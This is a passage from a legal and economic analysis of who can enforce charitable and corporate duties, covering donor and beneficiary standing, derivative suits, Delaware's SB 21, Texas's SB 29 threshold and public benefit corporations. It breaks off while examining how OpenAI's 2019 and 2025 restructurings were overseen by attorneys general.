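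When courts do let beneficiaries sue, the beneficiaries' motives usually fit the charity's purpose well. The widows, for example, wanted the free home that the trust was supposed to provide. But the beneficiaries of a charity for poor people cannot easily pay a lawyer, and one who sues successfully shares the result with everyone else in the group.

### Donors and settlors

Donors are more likely to have money and often care a great deal about what happens to their gift. At common law, however, a donor usually has no right to enforce the terms of a completed gift unless the gift agreement reserves one. The standard example is *Russell v. Yale University* (1999), reprinted in CALI's *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts*, a chapter of a free legal textbook. John Sterling, who died in 1918, left Yale money for buildings, and his trustees used some of it for the divinity school's quadrangle.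 In 1996 Yale approved a reorganisation that included demolishing large parts of the quadrangle. One of Sterling's heirs, several alumni donors and some students sued, arguing that they could because the attorney general had chosen not to take part. The Connecticut court dismissed the claims of all three groups and held that Sterling himself, if alive, would have had no right to sue either.

Two years later a New York court came close to the opposite rule. R. Brinkley Smithers, a recovered alcoholic, had promised a Manhattan hospital $10 million for an alcoholism treatment centre, with a right to approve its plans and staff. He stopped paying in 1978 because he thought the hospital was breaking its word. In 1983 he completed the gift on written conditions, which the hospital's president signed. In 1995, the year after Smithers died, the hospital announced that it would sell the centre's building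 and move the patients into a hospital ward.

His widow, Adele Smithers, demanded to see the accounts. After some resistance the hospital admitted it had been moving money from the centre's endowment into its general funds since before her husband's death. She told the attorney general, and the hospital returned nearly $5 million, though not the income the fund had lost. In 1998 the attorney general agreed to let the hospital sell the building and keep all but $1 million of the proceeds. The hospital had just closed its detoxification unit without telling him, and he learned of the closure from papers she filed in her own lawsuit.

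The office then changed its position repeatedly. It asked the trial court to dismiss her case, and the court did. Under a newly elected attorney general, it supported her appeal but still said the judges need not decide whether she could sue. It then negotiated a second settlement and again argued that she had no standing. Under this settlement, the hospital would devote all the net proceeds to the treatment fund and restore the lost income. The building's price was about $15 million, so the second settlement was worth up to $14 million more to the fund than the first.

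In *Smithers v. St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center* (2001), a majority of the New York Appellate Division held that the donor's widow could sue on behalf of his estate. They attributed the better settlement to her suit, and reasoned that since she could gain no money, only a real concern for the gift would have made her investigate. The dissenting judge thought the same fact should bar her suit. He argued that a limit on standing works because it depends on a plaintiff's legal interest and spares courts from examining motives, and she had admitted that she had "absolutely nothing to gain personally". Pennsylvania's judges used similar reasoning to turn away the Hershey alumni five years later.

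The facts explain part of the difference between the two courts. Smithers had bargained over detailed conditions, and his estate sued within a few years of his death. Sterling had left his trustees broad discretion, and his heir came forward almost eighty years later. But the courts also disagreed about what a gift is. In Connecticut, a donor who hands over the money leaves enforcement to the attorney general, unless the donor reserved the right to sue. The New York majority treated the gift as an agreement that the donor could still enforce. The disagreement therefore matters mainly when the gift documents don't mention a right to sue. Well-advised donors now reserve that right, but this doesn't help with older gifts whose donors died without doing so.

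#### Statutes and conditional gifts

Many states have changed the rule by statute. Section 405(c) of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law for states, lets the settlor of a charitable trust sue to enforce it. The American Law Institute's restatement of trust law takes the same position in section 94. Both apply to trusts, so they don't cover most gifts to nonprofit corporations.

Edwin and Karl Hardt gave more than $8 million from an estate to the Vitae Foundation, a Missouri charity that runs anti-abortion advertising. Most of the money was for campaigns in particular cities, and other donors were to match it. One of Vitae's directors of projects told the Hardts' lawyer that the money was paying for administration instead. The Hardts had the most interest in acting on this information, but the Missouri appeal court held that they had no right to sue. It found that the state's version of section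 405(c) did not cover a gift to a corporation, and it declined to follow *Smithers*. It also pointed out that the Hardts had apparently never asked the attorney general for help.

California has been more willing to let donors sue. A research foundation gave $1 million for a professorship in heart surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). If UCLA broke the terms, the money was to go to the university's San Francisco campus. The foundation alleged that UCLA had appointed an unqualified professor over its objection and the attorney general's. In *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), the California Court of Appeal read the agreement as a contract with a condition attached, which the donor could enforce. The court added that the donor could have sued even if the gift had created a charitable trust. The San Francisco campus had a financial reason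 to watch UCLA, but the same university system governs both campuses, so the donor was more likely to sue. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI raises the question of donors' standing again.

Donors' interests can differ from the public's even when a charity has behaved badly. According to the dissent in *Smithers*, the widow kept objecting to the second settlement partly because it let the hospital treat other addictions as well as alcoholism. A hospital might reasonably think that this would help more people, but her husband had given the money to treat alcoholism.

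### Suing with permission

A relator action adds a private plaintiff, who usually pays for the case, but leaves the attorney general in control. The attorney general can refuse permission to sue, as in the Arnold Arboretum dispute, and Halbach notes that the office can also direct the suit or end it. Relators are therefore most useful when an attorney general wants to sue but lacks money or information, and they don't help when the attorney general has been captured or would rather avoid the matter.

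Relators must also be willing to pay for a benefit that goes to the charity. The law professor Susan Gary, whom Halbach quotes, called relators the most promising way to involve private citizens but thought that "only the most dedicated observers of charity" would volunteer. (The federal False Claims Act deals with this by paying relators a share of what they recover.)

In England, a regulator can veto these lawsuits, but a judge can overrule it. Under section 115 of the Charities Act 2011, a charity's trustees, "any person interested" in it, or two inhabitants of the area that a local charity serves can bring *charity proceedings*. They first need permission from the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. The commission should normally refuse if it could deal with the problem under its own powers. If it refuses, they can ask a High Court judge instead. Under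 such a rule, two residents of Axtell's counties could at least have applied, and the arboretum's supporters could have taken the official's refusal to a judge.

The English system screens out weak cases before the charity has spent much on lawyers, but it is unclear who can apply. Jing (2021), in *Enforcing charitable trusts*, observes that Parliament first enacted the rule in 1853 and has never clearly defined an interested person, so the courts have struggled with the phrase ever since.

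### Sweet Briar College

Sweet Briar, a women's college in rural Virginia, shows what can happen when nobody is sure who may sue. In her will, Indiana Fletcher Williams left her family's plantation to found the college as "a perpetual memorial" to her daughter, and prohibited any sale of the land. On 3 March 2015 the directors announced that the college would close permanently that summer.

The directors had serious reasons. *The Will to Prevail* (Hurd, Taylor and colleagues, 2016), an account by lawyers on the side that opposed the closure, reports that $65 million of the college's $84 million endowment was restricted, and that the board said it could not spend this money on operations. The college had $25 million of debt and $28 million of overdue repairs, and consultants said it needed an endowment of $250 million. But the board had consulted neither the faculty nor the alumnae. A few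 weeks before the decision, it had accepted a $1 million gift from a donor's estate plan, and the interim president had written in thanks, "What a wonderful thing you have done!"

Alumnae formed an organisation, Saving Sweet Briar, and hired lawyers. The attorney general, Mark Herring, did not sue to stop the closure, but Ellen Bowyer, the attorney for Amherst County, where the college stands, sued in the state's name on 30 March. She alleged that the college was violating trust law and using money raised to run it to shut it down. Nonprofit Quarterly reported that Herring filed a brief arguing that she had no standing.

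In April the trial judge, James Updike, held that Bowyer had limited standing. He refused to stop the closure but barred the college from using donations to pay for it, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Judicial Standing Should Not Be the Only Standing That Matters*. He reasoned that trust law did not apply because Sweet Briar was a corporation. On 9 June the Supreme Court of Virginia called this an error in *Commonwealth of Virginia ex rel. Ellen Bowyer v. Sweet Briar Institute* (2015), since a corporation can hold property as a trustee. The court sent the case back and extended Updike's order until 24 June. It expressly declined to decide whether a county attorney had the authority to bring the suit.

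Bowyer, Saving Sweet Briar, the college and the attorney general settled on 20 June through a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2015). Saving Sweet Briar agreed to deliver $12 million in donations for the coming year, and Herring agreed to lift restrictions on $16 million of the endowment, according to Troutman's *Sweet Briar Settlement Reached*, a notice from the alumnae's law firm. At least thirteen directors were to leave the board, and the college stayed open.

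Bowyer's suit succeeded even though no court made a final ruling that she could bring it. The temporary order and the prospect of another hearing gave the alumnae time to raise money and gave the directors a reason to negotiate. If the courts had accepted Herring's argument in April, the college might have closed before anyone tested the board's plan. But Herring was also essential to the settlement, because the college needed his consent to spend the restricted money, and Bowyer had no power to give it.

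The outcome suggests that the directors gave up on the alumnae too early, though it does not prove that they were wrong about the finances. A $12 million pledge for one year is far less than a $250 million endowment, and spending restricted money to survive leaves less for later students. The alumnae had a motive and money but no clear right to sue, so they depended on a county official who was willing to try. Virginia's supreme court chose not to make a decision that the next group of alumnae in the state could rely on.

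### Nuisance suits and dead donors

The law professor Henry Hansmann argued in 1981 that donors should be able to enforce their gifts, and Rob Atkinson, another law professor, favoured wider standing in 1998. Halbach summarises Hansmann as saying that the fear of endless claims from many directions makes little sense when the plaintiff is the settlor, the person who created the trust, because a trust normally has only one settlor. The legal scholar John Langbein compared the settlor to someone who signs a contract for a third person's benefit and can insist that the other side perform it.

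Opponents point out that a large charity may have thousands of donors. *Holt*'s reassurance about small numbers does not apply to donors. *A Charitable Catch-22*, an article on Californian law after *L.B. Research*, describes the conflict between making charities honour gifts and protecting them from harassment by "any minor donor".

The enforcement inequality shows why this fear is reasonable. A private plaintiff may have enough to gain from a bad case to bring it anyway. Suppose an angry donor has a 5% chance of restoring $1 million to a restricted fund, and the charity must spend $300,000 defending itself. The expected recovery is only $50,000, so the suit would waste money even before counting the donor's own costs. The donor will still sue if vindication is worth more to them than their lawyers' bill. Anger and loyalty can lead people to bring cases that an official has too little motive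 to bring, but neither depends on how much the public would gain.

Halbach responded by proposing limits on the right to sue. Only people who had given a large part of the trust's funds would count as settlors. The right would end when the settlor died, except for a reasonable period to settle the estate. This rule would allow a suit by someone like Adele Smithers but not by Sterling's heir. A donor to an existing charity could enforce only the restriction on their own gift. These limits would prevent most of the nuisance suits that opponents describe, but the oldest trusts, including Hershey's and Axtell's, would depend on the attorney general as much as before.

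Another objection is that donors can misjudge what the public needs, and their instructions become less suitable over time. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, cites hundreds of millions of dollars reserved for the needy of wealthy Marin County, California, and a multi-billion-dollar trust whose donor wanted it spent on the care of dogs. Williams's will restricted Sweet Briar to white students. The college went to court in the 1960s to escape the restriction, and a federal court eventually barred Virginia from enforcing it.

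That history is a good reason not to treat a founder's wishes as sacred, but a weaker reason to leave enforcement to the state, because the state was the party the federal court had to restrain. Judges can modify obsolete or unlawful terms no matter who brings the case. Letting donors sue would make such terms more likely to reach a judge and make it harder for a charity and an attorney general to quietly agree to ignore them.

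Estimates of how many suits wider standing would produce are still mostly guesswork. Miree and Smith, in *The Unraveling of Donor Intent*, describe a growing number of lawsuits by donors and their families, including well-known disputes with Princeton and Tulane universities, but their evidence consists of individual cases. California is a better test, because directors there have been able to sue since 1964 and donors have had an encouraging precedent, *L.B. Research*, since 2005. One legal database lists eighteen later cases that cite it. Citations are a poor measure of lawsuits, because many cases settle or end in trial courts without a published opinion, but eighteen in about twenty years still seems few.

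The benefits are equally hard to measure. Desai and Yetman found no measurable effect from powers such as directors' standing to sue, perhaps because few directors sue or because the threat of a suit changes behaviour too little to appear in tax filings. To settle this, researchers would need to compare the number, merit and cost of suits in states that adopted section 405(c) and in states that did not, before and after the change.

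## Derivative suits and public benefit corporations

Directors can harm a company much as trustees can harm a charity, by neglecting it or by enriching themselves. The claim against them belongs to the company, but directors control the company's lawsuits, so they would have to decide to sue themselves. Company law avoids this problem with the *derivative suit*, in which a shareholder enforces the company's claim. Open Casebook's *Stockholder Litigation* contrasts it with a direct suit, in which shareholders defend their own rights. The money from a successful derivative suit goes to the company, so the shareholder gains only if the shares rise. The person with a motive to sue is usually the shareholder's lawyer, who receives part of the money the suit recovers.

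### From the complaint to the settlement

Delaware is the legal home of most large American companies, and its rules are the usual model. To bring a derivative suit, a shareholder must have held shares at the time of the alleged wrong, which stops people from buying shares to sue over past events, and must keep them until the case ends. Open Casebook notes that a single share is enough, because the statute sets no minimum holding for ordinary companies.

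The shareholder must then ask the board to sue, a step called *demand*, or persuade a judge that asking would be futile. The Delaware Supreme Court set the current test for futility in 2021 in *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg*, a case about Facebook. The judge considers the directors one by one. Directors cannot decide impartially if they gained something important from the alleged wrong, if they face a substantial risk of liability for it, or if they depend on someone who gained in that way or faces that risk. If this is true of at least half the board, the shareholder can go ahead with the suit without asking.

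A shareholder who asks the board to sue concedes, in effect, that the board is fit to decide, and judges rarely overturn its refusal. Shareholders' lawyers therefore usually argue that asking the board would be futile. They have to support that argument with detailed facts before they can force the company to hand over evidence, although Delaware lets shareholders inspect some company records first.

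Even when a judge excuses demand, the board can regain control of the case by appointing a *special litigation committee* of directors who had no part in the alleged wrong. The committee investigates and may ask the court to dismiss the suit. Under *Zapata v. Maldonado* (1981), the judge checks that the committee was independent, acted in good faith and had reasonable grounds, and can still refuse to dismiss if the suit seems good for the company. In *Ames*, by contrast, the Massachusetts judges would not examine an attorney general's reasons for declining to sue.

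Special litigation committees may have reason to clear their colleagues, but the pattern of companies' recoveries in Myers's study suggested that the committees paid more attention to the merits than scholars had recognised.

A court must also approve any settlement, and other shareholders can object to it. A settlement ends the company's claim for good. The people who negotiated it all want it approved, because the directors escape the claim and the lawyer collects a fee. If no shareholder objects, the judge hears from nobody who thinks the company should have received more.

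### What the lawyer expects to earn

Suppose directors have cost a company $50 million. A suit would cost $3 million and has a 40% chance of recovering the whole sum, so the expected recovery is $20 million. A shareholder with 0.1% of the shares expects to gain $20,000 and has no financial reason to pay $3 million. A lawyer who covers the costs in return for 20% of any recovery expects a fee of $4 million and a profit of $1 million. After the fee, the company still expects $16 million from a suit that its directors would not have brought. In the enforcement inequality, hiring this lawyer raises the enforcer's share, *s*, from 0.001 to 0.2.

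The lawyer will still turn down some suits that would benefit the company:

| Chance of winning $50 million | Expected recovery | Lawyer's expected fee | Lawyer's expected profit after $3 million in costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $20 million | $4 million | $1 million |
| 30% | $15 million | $3 million | nothing |
| 20% | $10 million | $2 million | a loss of $1 million |

A suit that costs $3 million and could recover $50 million is worth bringing for the company if the chance of success is above 6%. But a lawyer who pays the costs and receives 20% of the recovery needs a chance above 30%. The same problem affects small claims. A 60% chance of recovering $5 million is worth $3 million to the company but only $600,000 to the lawyer, who will refuse the case if it costs $1 million to bring.

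The fee can also make a bad suit profitable. Suppose a claim has a 5% chance of recovering $10 million, and the company would spend $2 million fighting it. The lawyer spends $100,000 on a complaint, then offers to settle if the company adopts new committee procedures and pays $800,000 in legal fees. The company saves $1.2 million by agreeing, and the lawyer makes $700,000 from a claim with an expected value of $500,000. The accused directors have even less reason to resist, because the company or its insurer pays.

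Something like this happened with merger lawsuits, most of which were class actions on behalf of shareholders rather than derivative suits. Shareholders' lawyers routinely challenged deals and settled for a fee and some extra disclosure about the merger. Because the cases always settled, nobody litigated the real claims, and the standards of deal-making fell. The Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's company cases, later acknowledged in an opinion on legal fees that its own awards may have added to the harm.

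In 2015, Delaware made it harder to win merger suits and to earn fees from them. Cain, Fisch and colleagues (2018), in *The Shifting Tides of Merger Litigation*, found that the number of suits and the size of fees then fell, while dismissals rose. Lawyers also moved to federal court, where they were filing 87% of merger cases by 2017, compared with 7% in 2005. Both responses are what one would expect if fees, rather than shareholders' complaints, determined where and how often lawyers sued.

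### What derivative suits recover

Scholars long thought the derivative suit was nearly extinct. *The Public and Private Faces of Derivative Lawsuits* covered every such suit filed in Delaware over two years and found relatively few. *Corporate Governance in the Courtroom* (Erickson 2010) examined the federal courts and found that shareholders were filing more derivative suits than securities class actions, in which investors claim damages for misleading statements. Few of the derivative suits produced any money. More often, the company agreed to governance changes, such as adding independent directors.

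*Parallel Derivative Action Settlement Outcomes* (Bulan, Davis and Hingorani, 2026) examines derivative suits that made much the same allegations as a securities class action against the same company. From 301 class actions that settled between 2019 and mid-2026 and had a derivative suit running alongside, the study identified 164 derivative settlements. Only 39 of these, or 24%, paid the company any money, and the median payment among them was $9.2 million. Governance reforms were included in 93% of the 164 settlements. The proportion paying money has barely changed from the 21% that an earlier study, cited in the paper, found among suits connected with class actions from 2005 to 2008.

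The lawyers' median fee was $0.8 million in cases where the company received no money. Whether the company got value for that fee depends on the reforms it agreed to. A stronger audit committee or whistleblower policy might prevent the next fraud, but a company can also agree to things it was going to do anyway. *Do the Merits Matter*, a study of suits over stock options that companies had backdated to days when the shares were cheaper, gives an example. The benefits credited to the settlement at Semtech, a chip company, included options that the company had repriced or cancelled long before and that the settlement agreement did not mention.

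Bulan and colleagues also found that derivative settlements that paid money tended to accompany larger class action settlements. The median class action settlement was $38.2 million in those cases and $12.2 million in the rest. The derivative settlements that paid money were about twice as likely to involve a related case by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator. Derivative suits therefore seem more likely to recover money when the case is stronger or larger, and this evidence does not support dismissing them as mere fee-hunting.

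Derivative suits that run alongside a class action also understate the value of derivative suits in general, because investors may already be getting compensation through the class action. Derivative suits add more when a person who controls a company takes money from it. *Forgotten Derivative Suit*, a survey of 294 cases about Delaware companies, concluded that large, prominent companies had developed substitutes for most of the benefits of derivative suits, but that the suits still played an essential role at other companies.

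Scholars disagree about whether Delaware's judges pay the lawyers too much. One of the awards that started the argument was a $266.7 million fee in a case about Dell Technologies. Choi, Erickson and Pritchard, in *Is Delaware Different?*, collected every derivative suit and class action about a public company filed in the Court of Chancery from 2017 to 2022. They found that lawyers earned a fee in 54% of cases, according to *Risky Business*, a response to their study on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. At that rate, a lawyer needs about 1.87 times the normal hourly rate in successful cases to make up for the cases that earn no fee. Choi and colleagues concluded that lawyers earn more than this on average. Prestipino and Klausner, in *Attorneys' Fee Awards in Delaware*, examined ten years of awards and found that typical fees were reasonable and the notorious ones were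 extreme outliers.

An average success rate is an unreliable guide to the right fee because it counts a quick settlement for governance reforms the same as a five-year case that ends in a trial, though the lawyer risks far more on the trial. Choi, Erickson and Pritchard found that Delaware's fees favour large recoveries and repeat players and undervalue smaller claims, so a breach that is serious for a small company may go unchallenged because no lawyer wants the case.

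### Delaware's Senate Bill 21

A legislature can weaken private enforcement by making suits harder to win, even if it doesn't change who has standing. Delaware did this in March 2025 with Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), which concerns deals between a company and its *controlling shareholder*, usually someone with a majority of the votes.

Delaware judges had long applied their strictest test, *entire fairness*, to such deals, which normally required defendants to prove that both the price and the process were fair. Judges could seldom decide that without hearing evidence, so the cases tended to survive early attempts to dismiss them and became expensive. From 2014, a controlling shareholder buying out the others could avoid the test if both a committee of independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders approved the deal. In 2024 Delaware's supreme court applied the same rule to other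 deals that gave the controlling shareholder a special benefit.

SB 21 makes either protection sufficient, except in buyouts. If a committee properly approves the deal, the shareholder cannot obtain damages or an order undoing the deal. The board decides which directors are disinterested enough to sit on the committee. In a listed company, the law presumes that directors are disinterested if the board has found them independent under the stock exchange's rules, though a plaintiff can try to rebut that presumption.

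Six weeks after the governor signed the bill, Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder in Clearway Energy, challenged it in a derivative suit. He alleged that Clearway had overpaid its majority shareholder for an asset connected to a wind project in Idaho. A committee had approved the $117 million deal, but Clearway's other shareholders had not voted on it. Under the 2024 rule, the committee's approval alone would not have spared the defendants a fairness review. Rutledge argued that Delaware's constitution guarantees the Court of Chancery its historic power to remedy breaches of fiduciary duty, and that the legislature could not take that power away.

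In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the legislature had changed the law that the Court of Chancery applies, not its power to hear cases. The lower court still decides whether a committee met the statute's conditions. The Supreme Court also upheld the statute's application to past deals, except in cases already pending on 17 February 2025.

In the $50 million example, if a change in the law cuts the chance of winning from 40% to 20%, the lawyer's expected fee falls to $2 million, which is less than the suit costs. Every shareholder keeps the right to sue, but no lawyer has a motive to take the case, although it is still worth $10 million to the company. According to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds SB 21!* (2026), SB 21 also limits shareholders' demands to see company records, which leaves them with less information.

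Its supporters reasonably argue that an independent committee can protect shareholders at much lower cost than a trial, and that under the old test a company might pay to settle a challenge to a fair deal. But Delaware also had a financial interest, because it collects a large part of its revenue from companies incorporated there and some had begun to leave. The law firm Fenwick's *Open for Business* (Bell, Kristy and colleagues, 2026) presents the ruling as protecting the state's reputation with business amid these departures. Boards and controlling shareholders usually start a company's move to another state, so a legislature anxious to keep companies has more reason to please them than to please the shareholders who bring derivative suits against them.

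### The Texas threshold

Texas has been competing for the same companies. In a statement in the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), the sponsor of Senate Bill 29 called Texas "America's business capital" and complained that it lagged behind Delaware in company law. The bill, which took effect in May 2025, lets listed companies adopt bylaws that bar derivative suits by anyone holding less than a set proportion of their shares, up to 3%. As enacted by the Texas Legislature, it lets shareholders combine their holdings to reach the threshold. It also stops lawyers from earning a fee when a suit produces only more disclosure, and it shields directors from liability unless they committed fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law, or acted beyond the company's powers.

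Southwest Airlines adopted a 3% threshold two days after the law took effect. The airline had long let passengers check two bags free, and in 2024 its executives estimated that ending the policy would reduce annual profit by about $300 million. Elliott Investment Management, which had bought about 11% of the company, wanted it to adopt practices common among other airlines, including bag fees. After a fight, Southwest gave Elliott's candidates five board seats, and the new board ended free bags. Vladimir Gusinsky, who owned 100 shares, sued the directors for breach of duty.

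In *Gusinsky v. Reynolds* (2026), a federal judge in the Northern District of Texas dismissed the case. Gusinsky had written to the board before the ownership threshold existed, but the threshold applied because he filed his suit afterwards. He owned 100 shares, worth about $3,000 by one estimate, and would have needed about 17 million, which at that price would have cost roughly $500 million. The judge also rejected his argument that the threshold was unlawfully retroactive and called the public interest served by the law "strong", according to Foley & Lardner's *Gusinsky v. Reynolds and What SB 29 Means for Texas Corporate Law*.

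Gusinsky was close to the kind of plaintiff the legislature meant to block. He had filed more than 30 earlier shareholder suits, according to The Texas Lawbook, and bag fees are the kind of business decision that courts usually leave to directors. But the threshold would also have stopped him if the directors had been stealing. Elliott's 11% stake cleared the threshold, but Elliott had wanted the airline to charge for bags.

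*Texas Corporate Law*, a web page by a corporate governance programme at Southern Methodist University, argues that large investors can easily reach 3%. By its calculation, the fund managers Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street each held more than that in ExxonMobil at the end of 2025. No other institution did, but 32 pairs of the others could have reached 3% together. The page argues that if none of these investors sues, shareholders have chosen not to use a right they still have.

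An investor that can sue may have little reason to. Suppose a fund manager's clients own 5% of the company in the $50 million example. The suit is worth about $1 million to them before fees. If the manager charges 0.05% of assets a year, it would earn about $500 annually from that gain, and suing might annoy a company whose employees' retirement savings it hopes to manage. Public pension funds are more likely to sue because they have fewer such ties, and they sometimes lead shareholder suits, but at a large company several would have to agree to act.

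### Public benefit corporations

The holders who can sue at Southwest at least share an interest in the company's value. In a *public benefit corporation* (PBC), the form that both OpenAI and Anthropic use, the law leaves shareholders to enforce a duty that partly serves other people's interests. Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation.

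Section 367 restricts who can sue over this balance. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. In an unlisted company worth $10 billion, they need $200 million of shares. If the company lists at the same value, they need only $2 million, or 0.02%. The 2019 version, Delaware Code's *§ 367 Derivative suits*, referred only to derivative suits, but the rule now covers any action to enforce the balance. Texas Business Organizations Code's *§ 21.958. Derivative Suits* sets the same thresholds for derivative suits in Texas PBCs.

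The threshold applies only to the balancing duty. A holder of one share could therefore sue the directors for letting a controlling shareholder overcharge the company, but not for abandoning the public benefit. The people the benefit is supposed to help cannot sue over it, because under section 365 directors owe them no duty on account of their interest in it. If a drug company's certificate promised affordable medicine and its board tripled the price, patients would have no claim under the statute. They might sue under consumer law if the company had lied to them in its advertising.

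Shareholders who qualify to sue face two more obstacles. First, the law treats directors as having done their duty if their decision was informed and disinterested, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. A board that considered the patients' interests and then raised the price could probably meet that standard. Second, unless the certificate provides otherwise, a failure to balance interests does not count as disloyalty or bad faith when the directors have no conflict of interest. Delaware lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for breaches that involve neither, so shareholders can often obtain only a court order.

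A lawyer paid 20% of the recovery has little financial reason to bring a derivative suit to make a company lower its prices, because a court order to do so recovers no money. Judges can award fees for suits that bring a company some benefit other than money, but a price cut costs the company money, so the lawyer would have to argue that the shareholders were better off with less profit.

A shareholder might also sue for the opposite reason, claiming that the directors gave too much to the public, because the balance includes shareholders' own financial interests. Section 367 does not favour plaintiffs who want more of the public benefit over those who want less, and an investor who wants higher profits has the stronger financial motive. This risk is one reason to defend the threshold, which keeps small shareholders from harassing a board that puts its mission ahead of profit.

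Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013, and no leading decision has yet held directors liable for getting the balance wrong. The lack of such a decision is weak evidence about how boards behave. Boards may be keeping their promises, investors may be settling disputes privately, or nobody with enough shares to sue may care.

#### Investors, index funds and reputation

Defenders of the form expect some investors to care about the mission. A founder or a charitable foundation may buy shares because of it, and the law requires a PBC's share certificates to identify it as a PBC, which helps such investors recognise one. These investors can also vote against directors, which is much cheaper than suing them. Their commitment to the mission raises *V* in the inequality, so they might act without a financial return.

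Their power tends to shrink as the company grows. Suppose a foundation buys 5% of a new company, which then raises money in four rounds, each time issuing new shares that make up a quarter of the resulting total. If the foundation buys none of them, its stake falls to 2.1% after the third round and 1.6% after the fourth. Unless it finds allies or the company lists its shares, it then loses the right to sue over the balance, at about the time the company has become big enough to do serious harm.

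Another reply is that investors who own a little of everything have a financial reason to defend the public interest. Suppose a company can earn an extra $100 million by doing $300 million of damage to other listed companies, for instance through pollution. An index fund with 5% of every listed company would gain $5 million and lose $15 million, so its clients would want the company to stop. However, the fund's manager would earn only about $5,000 a year from the $10 million difference, at the same 0.05% charge. The fund's returns would also leave out most harm that falls on people rather than companies, such as much of any damage to children's health.

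Reputation may do more to hold a PBC to its purpose than either kind of investor does. A company that sells itself to customers and staff as a force for good has a lot to lose if it is caught doing harm, but the statute gives outsiders little information. At least every two years, a PBC must report to its shareholders on its progress, using objectives and standards that its board chose. It need not publish the report or have anyone check it unless its certificate or bylaws require this.

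### Derivative suits in nonprofits

Some nonprofit corporations have *members*, who elect the directors and can sue on the corporation's behalf. New York requires 5% of a class of members to join in the suit. The American Bar Association's 1987 model statute allowed suits by members with 5% of the votes or by any fifty members, whichever was fewer, and also by any single director. These rules work well for clubs and professional associations, whose members know the organisation and use its services. Many charities have no voting members, because their boards choose their own successors. That leaves the directors to bring derivative suits, and *Holt* and *Turner v. Victoria* did little to change their reluctance to sue their colleagues.

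Members and directors also seldom have a fee to attract a lawyer, although a court could in principle pay one out of the money a suit recovers for a charity. In the earlier example of trustees who misused $40 million, with an even chance of recovering it, a lawyer on a 20% fee would expect $4 million from a suit costing $2 million. That is a better prospect than in the company case, and the suit would use none of the attorney general's budget.

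Few charity cases offer a lawyer a share of a large damages award. Volunteer directors often have some legal protection from damages and may not be able to pay a large judgment. Many plaintiffs do not want damages. The three trustees in *Holt* wanted their college to keep teaching osteopathy, and the Edes Home widows wanted the home to stay open. If Missouri had let the parents in Axtell's two counties sue, they would have asked the trustee to run a ranch and pay for college with money the trust already had, so a lawyer working for a percentage of damages would have earned nothing.

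## Who has held OpenAI to its charitable mission

OpenAI is a charity that controls a public benefit corporation, so charity law and company law both apply to it. The charity's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. Everyone is therefore a beneficiary, but belonging to such a large group doesn't give anyone standing to sue. Since 2015, two attorneys general, one donor and a committee of the charity's board have each had some power to hold OpenAI to its mission.

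### The 2019 transfer

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation that operated in California. According to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the founders agreed that a foundation would own the technology, which would be "used for the good of the world", and Musk gave about $38 million between 2016 and 2020.

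By 2017 the founders worried that building AGI would take far more money than donors would give. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, whose investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap. The nonprofit moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property to the subsidiary. It would share in the profits only after investors had reached the cap, which was above $250 billion. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and had committed $13 billion by early 2023.

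OpenAI's transfer of staff and inventions to its for-profit subsidiary resembled the transfer Blue Cross of California made to its own subsidiary, WellPoint, in 1993. OpenAI had a better defence, because its nonprofit still managed the subsidiary and could say that only the financing had changed. But it would be much harder to return the staff and inventions to the charity once they belonged to a company with outside investors.

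The attorneys general of Delaware and California both had standing to challenge the transfer and could have demanded documents, but neither went to court. They had little motive, since OpenAI was little known before it released ChatGPT in November 2022 and nobody had visibly lost anything. They may also have lacked information. OpenAI had announced the subsidiary publicly, but the judge in Musk's case found no evidence that Altman had told even Musk, a co-founder, the details of the cap or how much the nonprofit had transferred.

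### The October 2025 agreements

In December 2024 OpenAI published a plan to end the nonprofit's control. The business would become a public benefit corporation that ran itself, while the nonprofit would hold a minority of the shares and fund work in health care, education and science. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review that October, after news of the plan emerged, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also investigating. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI agreed in 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control after prompting from both offices.

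They were not the only people objecting. A former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two advocacy groups ran a campaign called Not For Private Gain, which had published an open letter to the attorneys general in April 2025. The campaign later compared OpenAI's old structure with the first plan and the final result in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025):

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
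|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's control of the business | Managed it | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints the company's directors and can block unsafe releases |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly worth $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares if the price rises tenfold |

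No statute gave the two officials a veto like the one California's attorney general has over hospital sales. They could only have asked a court to stop the restructuring. OpenAI waited for them anyway, presumably because a lawsuit could have delayed a very large transaction, which is also why HCA waited for Josh Stein in North Carolina. Jennings's office also had more capacity than most charity offices because she hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal.

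#### The terms

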